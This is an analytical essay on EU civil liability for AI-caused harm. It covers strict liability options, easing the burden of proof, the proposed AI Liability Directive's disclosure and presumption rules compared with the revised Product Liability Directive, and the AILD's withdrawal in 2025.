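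The scores are weak evidence. The Commission wrote that strict liability could prevent gaps in compensation even more effectively than easier proof, yet it gave all three options 4 points on that objective. Its economic estimates do not show what strict liability would have added either, because the consultants had modelled easier proof only in combination with strict liability, and the Commission then assumed the same 5% market gain for easier proof alone.

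The Commission could not use the scores to choose between options 1 and 3 either, because the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks its impact assessments, found the two practically identical and insisted on equal scores. The Commission chose option 3 for largely political reasons. Its promise to review strict liability partly met the Parliament's request and the wishes of citizens and NGOs, without imposing anything on businesses yet. It also suited the member states, most of which had taken no clear position, and the insurers, who said they lacked accident data for setting premiums.

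Article 5 of the proposed AI Liability Directive (AILD) provided for the review. Under the plan in the impact assessment, the Commission would examine which autonomous systems had reached the market, how often they injured bystanders, and whether victims still went uncompensated despite the easier rules of proof. Member states would report on court cases and settlements. The Commission expected insurers to have enough data by then to price the risk.

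### After the AILD

The Commission later abandoned the AILD, which would have required it to carry out the planned review and member states to collect the evidence. The Commission can still propose strict liability without that review. Some information will come from other sources, such as reports of serious incidents under the AI Act and the Commission's work on motor insurance for autonomous vehicles, but neither was designed to show how many victims fail to get compensation.

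While the directive was still under negotiation in September 2024, the Parliament's research service recommended that it also cover general-purpose AI (models suitable for many different tasks), according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

In July 2025, the Parliament published another study requested by its legal affairs committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* by Bertolini (2025), who also wrote the 2020 study. He recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator, to prevent member states from adopting conflicting rules. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, the study concluded that neither the revised PLD nor the AILD dealt adequately with the risks of such systems. MLex's *Strict liability for AI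 damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reported that Bertolini criticised the withdrawal of the AILD but thought the original proposal was worse than having no law. He wanted to rewrite it as a strict liability law.

Making a single operator liable would spare victims the search for the right defendant and meet the American Chamber of Commerce's objection to joint liability. The scope is more doubtful, because Bertolini's study uses the AI Act's definition of high risk, which includes software for selecting job applicants. Such software can do serious harm, but it does not injure passers-by, so the comparison with cars gives little reason to make its users strictly liable. The Commission's 2020 idea was narrower and easier to defend on this point.

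Businesses objected in 2021 and 2022 that dangerous autonomous systems did not exist yet and that national law was sufficient. The first argument weakens as more robots and driverless cars enter public streets. The second may hold for cars, which are subject to strict liability in almost every member state, but it is much less convincing for delivery robots in countries where their victims still have to prove fault.

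## The burden of proof and the AI Liability Directive

Without strict liability, a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot normally has to prove fault and causation to get compensation from the operator. In the 2020 report, the European Commission expected the "large majority" of AI applications to stay outside any strict liability scheme. It asked whether to change the burden of proof for these applications. Such a change could affect more victims than strict liability would.

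### Why fault and causation are hard to prove

An AI system adds a step between a person's mistake and the damage. The victim has to prove that someone made a mistake, that the mistake influenced what the system did, and that the system's behaviour caused the damage. The last point is often easy to prove because witnesses can see, for example, a robot run into someone, but they cannot see whether someone's mistake made it do so.

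In its impact assessment, the European Commission gave the example of a street-cleaning robot that fails to recognise a colourful pushchair in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner, and injures the baby inside. The vision software may have misread the image. Its supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install one. The employee supervising the robots remotely may not have paid attention, or someone may have interfered with the sensors. An expert with access to the robot's logs might be able to rule out an attack, but the Commission thought even the expert probably couldn't trace the collision to a particular cause.

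The Commission estimated that easier rules of proof would save victims about €2,000 per case on technical experts, while companies defending themselves might spend an extra €200 to €1,600. The estimate leaves out people who would never have sued because they could not identify the right defendant or thought they would lose.

The problem does not arise with every AI system. If a doctor follows wrong advice from diagnostic software, the patient can sue over the doctor's decision without having to explain how the software reached its result.

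### Easing or reversing the burden

Easing the burden of proof differs from reversing it. With a rebuttable presumption, the pedestrian might have to prove that the robot's operator ignored the instructions, and the court would then assume that this caused the collision. With a full reversal, the pedestrian would have to prove only the damage and the robot's involvement, and the operator would have to show that it was not at fault or that its fault did not cause the accident.

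At the webinars in June 2020, consumer representatives wanted victims to have to prove only that they had suffered damage. They argued that businesses know far more about their systems than consumers do, and that it is almost impossible for consumers to prove fault and even harder to prove causation. Some academics agreed, especially for discrimination cases. An organisation representing businesses, particularly smaller ones, wanted the burden of proof reversed for companies harmed by AI as well.

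Several technology companies saw no reason to depart from the general rules. One participant objected that providers should not have to prove they did nothing wrong. Large software companies would accept reversing the burden of proof only case by case, where the victim would otherwise find it prohibitively difficult to prove their case. Technology companies also wanted claimants to provide at least prima facie evidence, meaning enough to suggest wrongdoing unless the defendant can explain it away. Manufacturers would accept a reversal only where nobody could establish the facts, as in some traffic accidents.

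The objection about proving a negative is not very convincing for operators. An operator should have records to show that it cleaned the sensors, installed the updates and followed the instructions. A developer may find it harder to defend every design decision in a system that other companies have since modified.

In its 2020 submission, *Consultation on The White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the law faculty of Lusófona University of Porto called for a legal presumption that the AI developer was at fault. It wanted an EU regulation to establish this presumption because national liability laws differ. In the pushchair case, however, presuming fault would not be enough if the parents still had to prove that the developer's mistake caused the collision.

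The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* raised the question of who is responsible when a company builds another company's AI into its product. If large companies could not rely on their suppliers to accept responsibility, they might move the work in-house, which could harm competition and smaller suppliers.

### The answers from 2021–22

The table shows the results on proof from the 2021–22 consultation, as reported in the European Commission's impact assessment.

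| Proposed rule | All respondents | Businesses (of 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants must disclose the necessary technical information | 67% for, 14% against | 28 for, 27 against |
| If they refuse, courts infer what the information would have proved | 57% for, 33% against | 19 for, 54 against |
| If an AI provider breached its safety duties, courts infer that its fault caused the damage | 51% for | 26 for, 36 against |
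| Defendants bear the burden of proof on how a complex or opaque system works | 63% for, 27% against | 21 for, 54 against |

Businesses were almost evenly divided on disclosure, but most opposed any penalty for refusing to disclose evidence. Without a penalty, a company could withhold damaging evidence and leave the victim no better off. Some businesses feared for their intellectual property, which is a good reason to restrict who sees the evidence, but not to let companies withhold it.

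The last question concerned only the workings of the AI system, so it was narrower than a question about reversing the burden of proof in general. The Commission seems to have cited the support of 88% of citizens as approval for easing the burden, but the opposition of 63% of businesses as a reason not to reverse it.

The impact assessment contradicts itself on whether 45 businesses (54%) agreed or disagreed that victims of AI may be less protected. They must have disagreed. In total, 139 respondents agreed, including 74 citizens and 32 consumer organisations, ministries, NGOs and research institutions, and adding 45 businesses to those two groups would bring the total to at least 151. The Commission was therefore wrong to write that a majority of businesses had confirmed the problem. However, more businesses agreed than disagreed, by 35 to 24, that opaque AI could make it difficult for victims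 to prove their case.

### Why the Commission rejected a general reversal

The European Parliament asked in 2020 for a presumption that operators were at fault. The Commission's draft impact assessment did not explain why it left this out of the options, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board objected. In the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), the Board found "significant shortcomings" and gave a "positive opinion with reservations". The Commission later described this in its proposal as a positive opinion "with comments".

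The Board also asked why the Commission wanted to harmonise rules of proof only for AI when national liability laws differ for other products too. The Commission replied that AI was especially important to the EU's internal market. This explains its interest in AI, but not why differences between national laws would harm AI companies more than other companies.

The Commission expected its plan to add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. The Board also objected that the Commission had not shown that businesses would gain more than they lost, especially since businesses themselves seemed to disagree.

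In the final version, the European Commission preferred rebuttable presumptions to reversing the burden of proof because they would preserve the principle that victims normally have to prove their case under national law. It said a reversal would face political resistance and might discourage companies from using AI. A reversal would also put victims of AI in a better position than other victims, even where the system was simple and its behaviour easy to explain.

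The last argument is a good one against reversing the burden of proof for all AI systems. It is weaker against the expert group's 2019 recommendation to reverse the burden in particular situations, such as when a company has failed to record important data. In that case, the company itself has made the accident harder to explain.

### How the AILD would have worked

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the AILD. It would have applied to fault-based claims for damage caused by what an AI system did or failed to do. Articles 3 and 4 set out the following steps for high-risk AI systems:

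1. The victim asks the system's provider or user for evidence. The provider is usually the company that developed it, and the user may be the company operating it.
2. If the company refuses, the victim can ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing for damages. The victim must present enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.
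3. If a defendant disobeys the order, the court presumes that it breached the duty of care that the evidence was supposed to prove. The defendant can still prove that it complied.
4. Once the victim has proved fault, or the court has presumed it, the court can presume that the fault influenced the system's behaviour. This must be reasonably likely in the circumstances, and the purpose of the breached duty must be to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The victim must also prove that the system's behaviour caused the damage.
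5. The defendant can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

If a company operated a robot outside the area where it is supposed to run and an accident happened there, the court could presume a causal link. If the company had merely forgotten to register the robot with an authority, the court could not do so, because a missing registration would hardly affect how the robot drives.

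The presumption of causation would apply to claims against providers of high-risk systems only if the provider had breached certain requirements of the AI Act, such as those on training data, human oversight or cybersecurity. It would not apply if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. For AI systems that were not high-risk, the AILD offered no right to disclosure, and courts could presume causation only if they considered it excessively difficult to prove. Defendants who had used AI privately had additional protection.

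Article 3 also covered only evidence that a company actually had. The AILD contained no presumption against a company merely because it had never recorded the data.

### Evidence under the revised PLD

The revised PLD uses similar tools for claims against producers. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, claimants still bear the burden of proof, but defendants must disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Article 9 covers disclosure, and Article 10 covers the burden of proof, including rebuttable presumptions.

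| | Proposed AILD | Revised PLD |
|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | Anyone at fault, including operators | Manufacturers and certain other companies in the supply chain |
| What the court may presume | Breach of a duty; link between fault and the AI system's behaviour | Defect; link between defect and damage |
| Disclosure | High-risk AI systems, sometimes before a lawsuit or from companies the victim is not suing | All products, from the defendant in a lawsuit |
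| More favourable national rules | Allowed | Generally not allowed |

The AILD would have been more useful against operators and for types of damage that the revised PLD does not cover, such as discrimination. In its *Questions and answers* (2022), the European Commission gave the example of an AI recruitment service whose provider breaks the rules.

### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose a delivery robot leaves the area specified in its instructions, fails to detect a pedestrian in the dark and breaks the pedestrian's leg. The operator did not limit the robot's route properly, but the pedestrian does not know this.

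Under the rules of 2020, the pedestrian has a straightforward claim against the operator if national strict liability covers the robot. Otherwise, the pedestrian must find out what the operator did wrong and prove that it led to the collision. The pedestrian needs the instructions and the route data to do this, and national law determines whether the operator has to hand them over. The pedestrian could also sue the manufacturer under the old PLD, but would have to prove that the robot was defective.

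Under the AILD, the pedestrian could have asked a court to order the operator to disclose its data if the robot was a high-risk system. The data would have shown that the robot had left the permitted area, and the court could have presumed that this caused its failure to stop. The operator might have escaped liability by proving that someone had pushed the robot into the pedestrian. If the operator had ignored the disclosure order, the court would have presumed a breach of duty.

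Whether the street-cleaning robot was high-risk could have decided the case. The Commission treated it as high-risk but was not consistent about similar machines. In its questions and answers, it used parcel drones to illustrate how victims would get evidence about high-risk AI, but in the impact assessment it named autonomous drones as an example of systems outside the AI Act's requirements.

Under the revised PLD, which covers robots that come onto the market from 9 December 2026, the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer and request evidence such as test results. The pedestrian might argue that a robot that cannot detect people in the dark is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. If the court finds or presumes a defect that caused the injury, it does not matter which programmer made the mistake.

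If the robot was not defective and the operator misused it, the claim against the manufacturer fails. The pedestrian then has to sue the operator under national law, without the help the AILD would have provided. If the operator did nothing wrong either, the AILD would not have helped, because it would still have required fault.

### One law or two?

In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the Commission's approach "half-hearted". He criticised its reliance on disclosure and narrow presumptions, and thought the contrast between fault-based liability under the AILD and supposedly strict liability under the PLD was fictional. The two kinds of liability can be close, because a court deciding whether software is defective may have to ask whether a better design was possible, which resembles asking whether the developer was careless.

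Hacker wanted a single regulation that fully harmonised AI liability. It would impose truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should not cause harm, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. For systems such as credit scoring, which put some people at a disadvantage even when they work properly, he proposed rebuttable presumptions. He also objected to borrowing the AI Act's definition of high risk, since a system can be risky for society without posing the same risk to an individual.

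The European Commission kept the proposals separate because they covered different defendants, victims and types of damage. It also wanted the PLD to apply the same rules to all products, but it saw a particular problem under national liability law only with certain kinds of AI.

These are reasonable grounds for different rules, but the pedestrian may not know whether the operator or the manufacturer caused the accident, and may have to sue each under a separate set of rules. Hacker's single regulation would have been simpler for victims but harder to adopt, because it would have changed much more of national law. Keeping the proposals separate also allowed the PLD reform to become law while the AILD was stalled.

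### The withdrawal

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) was an updated draft that took account of the final AI Act. Members of the European Parliament still disagreed about the proposal at a committee meeting on 28 January 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Kosma Złotowski, a conservative, rejected it and wanted to see the effects of the revised PLD first. Svenja Hahn, a liberal, called it "profoundly unnecessary" and said that nobody knew of a case that existing law did not cover. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the proposal.

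Axel Voss, the conservative lawmaker in charge of the file, defended the proposal as a way to bring 27 national liability laws closer together. He was also willing to drop it if it added no value. His committee did not expect to vote before early 2026.

Waiting for the revised PLD would have provided useful evidence about claims against producers, but little about claims against operators. Hahn's point about the missing cases was stronger, because the Commission had justified the AILD largely by citing accidents it expected to happen.

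Two weeks later, on 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". LexisNexis reported that Commissioner Šefčovič had "serious doubts" that proposals stuck for years would move forward in 2025. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) said that American opposition might have influenced the decision, but noted that the proposal's prospects had already been poor.

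Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake", according to Newswav's *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August*. A Commission official said the Commission would wait for the views of the Parliament and the member states before finalising the withdrawal. The Polish government, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing work on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

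On 7 April, civil society groups including the consumer organisation BEUC, Article 19 and Mozilla asked the Commission to work on new AI liability rules. They argued that without such rules, a victim's chances of compensation would depend on the country (Kroet, *Commission should work on new AI Liability rules, civil society groups say*, 2025). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the AILD itself would have led to fragmented rules (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025).

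Virkkunen was partly right about fragmentation, because the AILD allowed member states to adopt rules more favourable to victims. But it would have given victims in every country the same minimum help with proof. Withdrawing it left the existing differences in place, so fragmentation was a better argument for stricter harmonisation than for withdrawal.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, the Commission would next assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.
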